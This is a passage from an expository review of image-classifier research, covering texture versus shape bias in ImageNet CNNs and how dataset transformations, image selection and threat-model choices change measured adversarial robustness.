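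The check also does not explain why the original network failed on the transformed images. It might have relied on a cue that the transformation removed, or something else about the new images, such as unfamiliar brushstrokes, might have caused the errors. Retraining would restore the accuracy in either case. Geirhos and colleagues also started the retraining from networks already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this gave better results, so the 79.0% partly depends on what the networks had learned from photographs.

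"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" combined the check with a restricted family of models, which comes close to measuring usable information. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image and cannot relate one patch to another. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels scored 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on it. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the scores were 86.4% and 48.9%. Stylisation therefore removed most of the evidence in small patches but left plenty for a network that could use the whole picture.

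### Texture against shape: Geirhos et al.

Stylized-ImageNet was part of an argument by Geirhos and colleagues that CNNs trained on ImageNet depend mainly on texture. Many researchers had assumed that CNNs recognise objects by shape, as people largely do. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, so a picture crowded with bottles counts as a "bottle texture".

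They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and chair. From these they made greyscale copies, silhouettes and Canny edge maps with black lines on white. They added 48 pictures of texture alone, for example a patch of elephant skin. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers gave the same pictures to four networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. These are the percentages of correct answers that Geirhos and colleagues report:

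| Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouette | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edge map | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Texture only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The scores on originals and textures are perfect because the researchers kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so they are less informative than the edge-map scores. People recognised 87% of the edge maps at a glance, so the maps must contain enough information, and the networks failed for some other reason. People also did better on edge maps than on silhouettes, which lack the inner contours, while all four networks did worse on edge maps.

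The silhouettes are a slight exception to the data-processing inequality. Geirhos and colleagues corrected them by hand, because a program cannot determine which shapes should be solid black, such as a car wheel, and which should not, such as a doughnut. A person who recognises the object and edits its outline to match may add information about the label.

These scores do not show why the networks failed on edge maps, because the networks had never seen line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues point out this problem themselves, and it led them to a different experiment. Using style transfer, they made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They told participants that there was no right answer. The score, called shape bias, is

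shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). The formula ignores answers that match neither, and many of the pictures were hard for people and networks alike. A network that answers "cat" 20 times, "elephant" 30 times and something else 50 times gets the same 40% as one that answers "cat" 40 times and "elephant" 60 times.

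Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. It also raised accuracy on edge maps from 18% to 49%, although the training data contained no edge maps. Accuracy on silhouettes fell from 54% to 44%. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the bias toward texture comes from the ImageNet data and is not built into the networks.

They also argue that recognising objects by shape makes a network more robust to noise and other distortions. The evidence is mixed. On a standard set of 15 image corruptions, a network trained only on stylised pictures did slightly worse than one trained on ordinary pictures, with an error score of 77.3 against 76.7, despite its much higher shape bias. Training on both kinds of picture together reduced the score to 69.3, but part of that benefit may come from more varied training images rather than from shape bias.

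### Removing one cue at a time: Burgert et al.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to the mixed pictures. The transferred textures carry colour and pieces of shape, a problem that *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also criticises. Style transfer spreads the texture across both the object and the background, so the texture class takes up more of the picture. The icons that participants clicked on showed outlines of objects, which may have nudged people towards shape.

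A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the point about backgrounds. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture weakened. They considered these images harder to interpret because the images separate texture from shape less cleanly.

Burgert and colleagues' more basic objection is that a mixed picture shows which cue a classifier follows when two cues conflict, whereas in ordinary photographs the cues agree. They propose weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy the classifier keeps. They reduce texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour and so smooths surfaces without blurring strong edges. They remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale, and disrupt shape by cutting it into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid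 is meant to break up global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide, is meant to break up local shape too.

The researchers checked the filters on 800 ImageNet pictures. They used two proxies for texture: how much brightness varies within small windows, and the share of the picture's energy in fine detail. Their two proxies for shape compare the edges and brightness gradients of the altered picture with those of the original. On a scale where the original picture scores 1, the bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. Gaussian blur removed more of both, leaving 0.35 of the texture and 0.66 of the shape. Shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left 1.00 of the texture and 0.18 of the shape. However, the researchers capped the texture measures at 1, so the shuffling score would not include any fine detail added by the new patch boundaries.

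Twenty people took part in the study. They saw 800 pictures from the same 16 categories, each in only one version, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". Every 100 trials an attention test told them to click on a wrong category, and the researchers discarded results where a participant failed it. The networks saw the same pictures. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each classifier kept:

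| Classifier | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture reduced | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

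ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture and only 28% after 6 × 6 shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude from this that CNNs depend mostly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Accepting the most probable category instead raised the 28% to 36% and left the order of the conditions unchanged.

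The 16 categories are easy to tell apart, which probably makes texture look less important than it is. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% after shuffling. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, but losing part of the texture reduced accuracy far more than it did with the 16 categories. In tests on other datasets, texture was considerably more important for satellite and aerial photographs, as was colour for most of the medical datasets.

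### How far the two studies contradict each other

The measurements by Geirhos and colleagues and by Burgert and colleagues are largely compatible, although their papers' titles contradict each other. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points for matching texture and 2 points for matching shape. A cat scores 5 points in an ordinary image, 2 without its texture and 3 without its shape, and the network recognises it in all three cases as long as no other class scores higher. Removing either cue alone therefore doesn't lower accuracy. But the network always classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, which scores 3 points to the cat's 2. Geirhos and colleagues would report a shape bias of zero for this network, and Burgert and colleagues would find no reliance on texture.

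The two groups agree that the bias is not inherent. Geirhos and colleagues had already traced it to the training data, and Burgert and colleagues show that modern training changes what a network relies on.

The two groups also draw the line between texture and shape in different places. Geirhos and colleagues compared texture with the global shape of an object. The closest comparison in the results of Burgert and colleagues is between reduced texture and 3 × 3 shuffling. Eleven of their twelve networks lost more accuracy from reduced texture than from shuffling, while people lost slightly more from shuffling. Geirhos and colleagues would predict this pattern, although the differences are often small and the two transformations are not matched in strength. The large effect that Burgert and colleagues found concerns local shape, some of which Geirhos and colleagues would count as texture. For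 example, if a chair were made of tiny bottles, Geirhos and colleagues would count the bottles as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count them as local shape.

The 6 × 6 shuffling result is still disputed. Pieces 37 pixels wide should preserve most textures, so a network that relied only on texture should still score well, but ResNet-50 with basic training did not. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the texture claim, though its strength depends on how much of the damage came from the cuts between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing the patch boundaries over unshuffled pictures. On a 4 × 4 grid, the boundaries alone reduced ResNet-50's score to 0.809, and shuffling reduced it to 0.548. On an 8 × 8 grid, the scores were 0.540 and 0.069. The boundaries alone do a lot of harm, but shuffling does clearly more. The modern training recipe also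 includes pasting rectangles from one picture into another, so the better score it gives after shuffling may partly come from training on such cuts.

The comparison between texture and local shape is also uneven. The bilateral filter removes about half of the measured texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling removes more than four-fifths of the measured shape, and the two scales may not be comparable. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce cues without eliminating them. The results for ResNet-50 show how much this matters. It kept about 80% of its accuracy on filtered photographs but recognised only 18% of the edge maps that Geirhos and colleagues made. Both transformations suppress texture, but edge detection also removes colour and shading and turns a photograph into a line drawing.

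## Can a change that keeps an image's meaning alter measured robustness?

Some transformations remove no information. Turning every picture into its negative, for example, is exactly reversible and should make the labels no harder to learn. Ding and colleagues found that robustness is less stable than clean accuracy under changes that preserve a picture's meaning. One of their transformations lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points and raised robust accuracy by 36.

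As with the edge maps, they trained and attacked their networks on the transformed pictures, using two networks for each version of a dataset. They trained the first in the ordinary way, and its clean accuracy shows how hard the pictures are to classify. They trained the second adversarially, and its robust accuracy shows how hard it is to train a robust network on them.

### Why a reversible change can help or hurt an attacker

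A transformation T that never turns two different images into the same one leaves the Bayes error unchanged. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could reach on a dataset. Because T keeps different images different, it has an inverse T⁻¹. If a classifier h* reaches the Bayes error on the original images, then a classifier that applies T⁻¹ followed by h* makes the same mistakes on the transformed images. No classifier can do better on the transformed images, because applying T first would turn it into a better classifier for the originals.

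This argument fails under attack, because the budget ε applies to the transformed picture. Suppose each picture is a single pixel, with a value of 0.4 in one class and 0.6 in the other, and ε = 0.15. The attacker can move both pixels to 0.5, and whatever label a classifier gives to 0.5 is wrong for one of them. If we stretch the values so that 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1, the attacker can raise the first only to 0.15 and lower the second only to 0.85, so a threshold at 0.5 is always right. Stretching therefore makes perfect robust accuracy possible, although perfect clean accuracy was already possible without it.

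### One pixel against the sum of all pixels

The first theoretical example in the paper pushes this contrast to an extreme. A picture consists of d pixel values, each drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. In the first version of the task, the label is 1 if the first pixel is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The perfect classifier looks only at that pixel, so the attacker succeeds only if its value lies within ε of 1/2. That band is 2ε wide, and the robust error is

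RR = 2ε.

In the second version, the label is 1 if the sum S of all the pixels is above d/2. The attacker can now move every pixel by ε in the same direction, which shifts the sum by dε. A picture is safe only if its sum is at least that far from d/2. The sum has an average of d/2 and a variance of dσ², where σ² is the variance of one pixel, and Chebyshev's inequality limits how often it strays far from its average:

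P( |S − d/2| ≥ dε ) ≤ dσ² / (dε)² = σ² / (dε²).

Ding and colleagues set σ² to 1/4, the largest variance that a value between 0 and 1 can have. This gives

RR ≥ 1 − 1/(4dε²).

A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072 values, and the usual budget is ε = 8/255. The clean error is then zero in both versions, but the robust error is about 6% in the first and at least 92% in the second. This is because only one of the attacker's 3,072 changes has any effect in the first version, while all of them add up in the second. The 92% bound is loose. A uniformly distributed pixel has a variance of 1/12, so the standard deviation of the sum is √(3,072/12) = 16, while the attacker can shift the sum by about 96. Only a few pictures in a billion lie that far from the average.

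Each label covers half of the possible pictures in both versions, so a reversible map from one version to the other exists. But this map is a mathematical construction that would scramble the pictures, and no realistic image filter resembles it. The 92% applies to the classifier with perfect clean accuracy, whereas a classifier that always answered 1 would have a robust error of only 50%. The example shows that requiring perfect clean accuracy can greatly reduce robustness on one dataset and reduce it only slightly on another.

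### Evenly spread pictures and binarised digits

A second result in the paper covers every classifier with perfect clean accuracy. It again assumes that the pictures fill the space of possible pixel values evenly, and that there are ten equally common classes and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spreading that budget evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each pixel value by about 2.3 brightness levels. A theorem about high-dimensional spaces implies that, for any given class, at least 99.4% of all possible pictures lie within 0.5 of a picture outside that class. The safe pictures in each class therefore make up at most about 0.56% of all possible pictures, or 5.6% for all ten classes, so the attacker can defeat at least 94% of the pictures.

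Real images are not spread evenly through the space, and Ding and colleagues got the opposite result with one dataset. They rounded every pixel in MNIST to 0 or 1 and trained a small network with a method by Wong and Kolter, which also proves an upper limit on the error under any attack within the budget. On this binarised MNIST, the network had a clean accuracy of 97.65% and a provable robust error of 3.00%, so no attack within the budget could add more than 0.65 percentage points to the clean error of 2.35%.

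On ordinary MNIST, the same method could only guarantee a robust error of at most 37.70%. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the datasets, because this kind of proof can give an upper bound far above the true error. With adversarial training and PGD evaluation instead, robust accuracy was 98.1% on binarised MNIST and 95.1% on the original.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, explain why the impossibility result doesn't rule out the robust network. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its pictures in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. If every class has such a region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier must exist. Binarised digits occupy only the corners of the space, where every value is 0 or 1, so the theorem about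 evenly spread pictures doesn't apply to them.

### Smoothing digits and saturating photographs

MNIST pixels are mostly near black or white, while CIFAR-10 has a full range of shades. To find out whether this explains the difference in robustness, Ding and colleagues made each dataset more like the other. They smoothed the MNIST digits by averaging each pixel over a small square and keeping the original value wherever it was brighter. This gives the digits soft grey borders without thinning the strokes. They made CIFAR-10 more extreme with a "saturation" formula that acts on each pixel value x separately:

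x̂ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2.

Pixel values don't change at p = 2. Higher p pushes them towards 0 and 1, and p = ∞ makes every value exactly 0 or 1. For example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. Setting p = 1 does the reverse and lowers 0.6 to 0.52.

The table gives the main results and those for Fashion-MNIST and its edge maps, all in percent. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

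| Version of the dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
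| CIFAR-10, original (level 2) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, level ∞ | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7 | 81.2 | 65.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, edge maps | 88.3 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

Smoothing MNIST images hardly affects ordinary training but lowers robust accuracy by 12 percentage points. Saturating CIFAR-10 images to level 16 nearly doubles robust accuracy. At that level, the attack changes almost none of the network's answers, so nearly all of the remaining errors also occur without the attack.

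Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at just under 80%, probably because strong saturation reduces the task to classifying binarised pictures. CIFAR-10 stores brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, so no pixel is exactly mid-grey. At saturation level 8, the formula moves even the two levels nearest the middle, 127 and 128, to about 0.125 away from 0.5, which is four times the attack's budget. Rounding the attacked picture therefore restores the binarised picture exactly. An ordinary network trained on binarised pictures classifies 80.3% of them correctly, so a classifier that rounds first and then uses this network would have a robust accuracy of 80.3% at level 8 or above, against any attack within that budget. The adversarially trained networks come close, with 78.1% to 79.9%.

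The clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks suggests that they use little more than the rounded picture. An ordinary network still reaches 92.9% at level 16, so the finer shades must still be there. But the formula has reduced them to tiny differences. Every value that was between 0.8 and 1 now lies within 0.031 of white, which is the size of the attack budget. An attacker can erase such differences, and the adversarially trained network does about as well without attack (79.9%) as it would on pictures that lacked them. A transformation can therefore be lossless for a network that uses exact pixel values but remove much of the usable information for one that has to tolerate small changes.

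These calculations also make up for a limitation of the experiment. Ding and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks only with 10-step PGD, and a stronger attack might lower the scores. But the calculations show that at level 8 and above, a robust accuracy of about 80% is attainable even if PGD missed some of these networks' vulnerabilities.

### Brightness settings

Cameras and photo software routinely apply gamma correction, a milder change than such heavy saturation, which replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. A γ below 1 brightens the picture and a γ above 1 darkens it. Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of CIFAR-10 with γ from 0.6 to 1.4. Clean accuracy after ordinary training stayed almost the same. After adversarial training, both clean and robust accuracy varied widely with γ, though the researchers show this only in a graph, without giving the numbers.

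Gamma correction could alter measured robustness by changing the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in a shadow have values of 0.05 and 0.10. An attacker who moves each by 8/255 towards the other can close a gap of up to 0.063, which is enough to erase the 0.05 difference between them. With γ = 0.6 the gap widens to 0.085, too large for the attacker to close, whereas with γ = 1.4 it narrows to 0.025. The effect is reversed in bright areas, so which setting helps depends on whether a dataset's useful detail lies in dark or bright areas.

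The same training method could therefore get quite different robustness scores on two collections of the same objects photographed with different exposure settings. A developer who measures robustness on one collection may over- or underestimate it for the images the system later receives.

### Two harder versions of MNIST

Fashion-MNIST photographs and their edge maps are both harder to classify than MNIST, and the edge maps are harder than the photographs. But after adversarial training, accuracy under attack is 86.6% on the edge maps and 65.3% on the photographs. The training lowers clean accuracy by 11.5 points on the photographs and 1.1 on the edge maps. The attack lowers accuracy by a further 15.9 points on the photographs and 0.6 on the edge maps.

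Ding and colleagues attribute this to the pixel values. They describe the edge maps as "more complex binary symbols", harder to tell apart than digits but just as easy to protect. This explanation fits their results on binarised MNIST and saturated CIFAR-10. But edge detection also removes shading and most of the garment's surface, and the experiment does not separate these effects from the effect of having only two pixel values. Fashion-MNIST photographs rounded to black and white, without edge detection, would be a useful comparison.

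The two datasets could also rank defences differently. On the edge maps, a new defence can gain at most 0.6 points over adversarial training by resisting the attack better, and any further gain has to come from higher clean accuracy. A hypothetical defence with 92% clean accuracy that lost 4 points under attack would have a robust accuracy of 88%. It would beat the 86.6% of adversarial training even though the attack reduced its accuracy by far more. On the photographs, a new defence has plenty of room to improve by resisting the attack better. The researchers tested only one defence, so they did not observe a change in ranking, but given their figures, one could easily happen.

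### Explanations that fall short

Saturation pushes pixel values towards 0 and 1, which limits how an attacker can change them. A value of 0.5 can move by ε in both directions, but a value of 0 can only rise. If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture is 0 or 1, the space of permitted changes is smaller by a factor of 2³⁰⁷² than if every value were at least ε from both limits. Ding and colleagues tested whether this smaller "perturbable volume" protects saturated pictures by letting the attacker go below 0 and above 1, which gives every picture the same volume. Robust accuracy on the fully saturated pictures barely changed, falling from 79.7% to 79.4%. The largest drop was on binarised MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%, which is still above the 95.1% for the original digits. The researchers therefore rejected the hypothesis that the smaller volume explains the robustness of saturated pictures.

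They next considered the distance between classes. Pushing values apart also pushes pictures apart, and an attacker should have more trouble turning one class into another when the classes are farther apart. The researchers measured the ℓ2 distance from the pictures in each class to their nearest neighbours in other classes, which rose with robust accuracy across most of their datasets. To test the link, they shrank the contrast of original and binarised MNIST until the distances matched those of smoothed MNIST. At the same distance of 7.12, robust accuracy still varied, from 91.3% on the smoothed digits to 94.6% on the low-contrast originals and 98.6% on the low-contrast binarised digits.

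The gap between pixel values may explain the last of these figures. Reducing the contrast leaves the binarised digits with values of about 0.09 and 0.91, so an attacker with ε = 0.3 still cannot push either one past 0.5, but smoothing creates grey pixels that the attacker can push past it. The ℓ2 distance is summed over the whole picture, so it does not capture this difference. Using ℓ2 was a compromise, because the attacks are limited in ℓ∞, but the ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is almost always close to 1 and so distinguishes them poorly.

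*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) found a related pattern in natural and medical image datasets. Networks were less robust to a one-step attack when the dataset had higher "label sharpness", which is roughly how similar two images can be and still have different labels. This is again a correlation between datasets, and the contrast experiment gives reason not to treat such correlations as causal.

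Wider networks did not remove the differences in robustness between versions of MNIST. In theory, the less robust datasets might need larger networks, because a narrow gap between classes requires a more complex boundary once an attacker can push images into the gap. The researchers varied the width of their networks and found that, on MNIST, widening them beyond the standard width didn't help further. Even the narrowest network had a robust accuracy of 94.5% on binarised MNIST, while no network exceeded 86.9% on digits smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels. On the original CIFAR-10, extra width improved robustness only on the training images. Quadrupling the standard width (from a factor of 1 to 4) raised robust accuracy on those images from 50.4% to 90.3%, but on the test images it fell from 45.5% to 43.2%.

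That failure suggests a shortage of training pictures, the last explanation the researchers tried. On the MNIST variants, robust accuracy stopped improving at about 27,000 training pictures, so more data would probably not improve it on the smoothed digits. On the CIFAR-10 variants, it was still rising when the researchers used the whole training set. Binarised MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10 also needed different amounts of data, although the pixel values in both are only zeros and ones. The researchers conclude that none of their explanations accounts for all the results.

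### What later work adds

Theory and experiments both indicate that robustness can require much more data than clean accuracy. *Adversarially robust generalization requires more data*, which Ding and colleagues build on, had already found that two datasets can require similar numbers of examples for ordinary training but considerably different numbers for robust training. On MNIST, adding a thresholding step to the network greatly reduced the number of examples required. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs problems in which a robust classifier exists but is almost impossible to learn. With n training examples, the average error under attack is at least 1/2 − n/2ᵈ, where d is the dimension of the problem. For 60,000 examples, a dimension of 23 keeps that error at 49% or more, which is at best barely better than guessing between two classes.

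A low robust accuracy can therefore mean that no robust classifier exists for the dataset or that training failed to find one. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) offers a way to tell which, for two classes at a time. The method treats an attack as moving examples of one class onto examples of the other, and uses the optimal way of doing so to calculate the smallest error that any classifier could have. The paper uses this to study how far trained networks are from the optimum on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The calculation would be valuable for a derived benchmark because it depends only on the images and the attack budget.

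More recent evidence suggests that data was part of the problem on CIFAR-10. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, review work in which large synthetic training sets and larger networks raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 until it levelled off near 90%. Part of the remaining error comes from attacked pictures that fool people too. They also cite the sensitivity to input data as a critical finding, but they do not retest it. Their own experiments compared 36 existing models under visible changes of unlimited size, such as geometric masks, style shifts and corruptions. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of about 3 points in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of about 13 points. Since the models with more data also tended to be larger, these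 figures don't cleanly separate the two factors.

The closest recent parallel to the 2019 experiments is a study that varied image resolution. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators, and shrank each set to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across. They trained and attacked each network at a single resolution, then found the smallest mean squared change that made it misclassify 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

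Larger pictures were easier to attack in all three sets. As size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, the change needed to fool the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 for the food photographs and more than 20 for the generated pictures. The typical change per value fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 brightness levels for food and from 2.2 to 0.45 for the generated pictures. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, had already named input size and contrast as key factors after comparing five standard datasets. Those datasets also differ in subject matter, which the resizing experiment holds fixed.

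Shrinking a picture destroys detail, and clean accuracy was typically lower at low resolution, so resizing is not a lossless change. The direction of the trend also depends on the measure. The larger pictures are more fragile per pixel, which matters for whether anyone would notice the attack, but they are not more fragile under a fixed ℓ2 budget for the whole picture. A picture 400 pixels across has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels across, and the total ℓ2 change needed to attack the food photographs rose with resolution, from about 2.0 to 5.2.

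Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that their pictures meet the condition that Pal and colleagues had proved necessary for robustness, since the estimated volume that each class occupies shrank at least exponentially as resolution increased. The exact values are uncertain because the researchers had to add flipped, cropped and otherwise edited copies of their pictures to make the estimates. But the pictures are clearly not spread evenly, so theorems that assume they are cannot explain why the larger ones were easier to attack. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry combined with the data or the design of neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats robustness as depending on how the distance measure, the data and the classifier interact.

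### Choosing test images that resist attack

Choosing different test images can change measured robustness even if no pixels are altered, because some images are much harder to attack than others. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) collected about a million photographs from Flickr, using the ImageNet categories as search terms. They kept the 434,337 that three ordinary ImageNet networks all classified correctly. After a PGD attack at ε = 0.01, about 2.5 brightness levels, only 15,554 of these images (3.6%) kept their correct label on all three networks.

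They called this collection ImageNet-R, a name it unfortunately shares with a better-known set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The table compares accuracy under PGD on 5,000 of these images with accuracy on 5,000 random ImageNet images, in percent:

| Network | Used to select the images? | Random images, ε = 0.01 | Selected images, ε = 0.01 | Selected images, ε = 0.02 | Selected images, ε = 0.04 |
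|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 0.0 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 17.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 0.4 | 100 | 54.6 | 22.9 |
| VGG-16 | No | 0.0 | 54.1 | 26.1 | 10.9 |

The scores near 100% follow from the selection, since the collection contains only images on which these networks withstood this attack. The result for VGG-16 is more informative because that network was not used in the selection. It still withstood the attack on more than half of the images, and three other networks not used in the selection scored between 41% and 58%. Resistance to attack therefore depends partly on the image, although much of it is specific to the network.

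The choice of images also affects how good a defence looks. Pestana and colleagues tested a defence that tries to clean each image before DenseNet-121 classifies it. Under PGD at ε = 0.04, accuracy with this defence was 83.5% on a selected group of images and 6% on a set from outside that group. Reporting only the first figure would make the problem look nearly solved. They say that some published defences have been tested on hand-picked images, and they propose reporting the share of a test set that survives a stated attack without any defence. For DenseNet-121 at ε = 0.01, that share was 0.07 in one of their ordinary sets and 1.00 in a selected one.

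They also trained simple classifiers to recognise hard-to-attack images from 72 measures of greyscale texture. The best was right 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and images with little difference between neighbouring pixels were more likely to be hard to attack. This seems to conflict with the MNIST experiments, in which smoothing lowered robustness, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The texture study compared different images on the same networks, whereas the MNIST experiments involved retraining the network after changing every image.

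Later work supports the idea that some images are generally easier to attack. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) found that the order of images from easiest to hardest to attack is almost the same across attack methods. Its ranking requires trained networks, but *OTI* (2026) proposes a measure that needs only the image.

A derived benchmark can acquire this kind of bias by accident. Suppose its maker runs an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST and discards the edge maps that come out blank or unreadable. The remaining garments have strong, simple outlines, and they may have been harder to attack even as photographs. Comparing their edge maps with the full set of photographs would then mix the effect of edge detection with the effect of discarding images. The maker can avoid this by removing the same garments from the photographs before comparing scores.

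## Where does the attacker act, and what counts as a small change?

An attacker limited to ε = 0.3 can turn a mid-grey pixel in a photograph dark grey or light grey, but cannot push a black or white pixel in an edge map past mid-grey. The same limit therefore allows a serious attack on the photograph but only a weak one on the edge map. Anyone who transforms a dataset must redefine the threat model by deciding whether the attacker may alter the original or the transformed image, and how to measure the change.

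### Why rounding defeats a small budget

Suppose every pixel of an edge map z is 0 or 1, and the attacker may change each one by at most ε, with ε below 0.5. A black pixel then stays below 0.5 and a white one stays above it. Let R be the operation that rounds each value to the nearer of 0 and 1. For every permitted change δ,

R(z + δ) = z.

A classifier f that receives the rounded map gives the same output with and without the attack, because f(R(z + δ)) = f(z). Its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the map unchanged. The best possible robust accuracy on such maps is therefore the best possible clean accuracy, and the test measures only clean accuracy.

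Ding and colleagues' ordinary network classified 88.3% of the Fashion-MNIST edge maps correctly. With a rounding step in front of the network, its accuracy would stay at 88.3% at ε = 0.3, whatever method the attacker used. Adversarial training, which takes far more computation, reached 86.6%. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns all the maps into the same grey square, so no classifier can beat 10% on ten equally common classes.

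Borji's results on Fashion-MNIST show how much the rounding step matters. The table gives accuracy in percent under 40-step PGD for networks without adversarial training. Borji did not round the attacked maps, so the third row is calculated from the clean accuracy.

| What the attacker alters | No attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph, with no edge detection | 79.8 | 65.9 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
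| The edge map | 77.5 | 71.1 | 37.0 | 0.2 |
| The edge map, with rounding afterwards | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| The photograph, with edge detection afterwards | 77.5 | 75.7 | 68.3 | 38.0 |

At a budget of 64/255, the same network on the same edge maps scores 0.2% without rounding and 77.5% with it, and rounding takes one line of code. The 0.2% is a real failure of that network, which did not learn to ignore faint greys, but it is weak evidence of how hard the edge maps are to protect. Borji's adversarially trained network reached 57.4% at this budget, well below what rounding would give.

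Rounding does not protect graded edge maps, such as those from a Sobel filter, and the effect of a given budget on them depends on how the dataset's maker rescaled the values. Suppose an edge has a gradient magnitude of 80. If the maker divides every magnitude by 1,020, the edge's brightness is 0.078, and an attacker with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) can remove 40% of it. If the maker instead divides by 400, the largest magnitude in that picture, the edge's brightness is 0.2 and the attacker can remove only 16%. A model would look more robust on the second dataset, although the detector found the same edges in both.

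### Counting flipped pixels

A more natural limit for a binary map is the number of pixels the attacker may flip. Rounding is useless against such an attack because the altered map still contains only zeros and ones.

If the attacker may flip one pixel, a Fashion-MNIST edge map has only 784 altered versions. A tester can try them all and obtain the exact robust accuracy, which is almost never possible with photographs. Two flips give another 306,936 versions, which is still manageable for a small network. Five flips give about 2.4 trillion, so the tester can search only some of them, and the result is again only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

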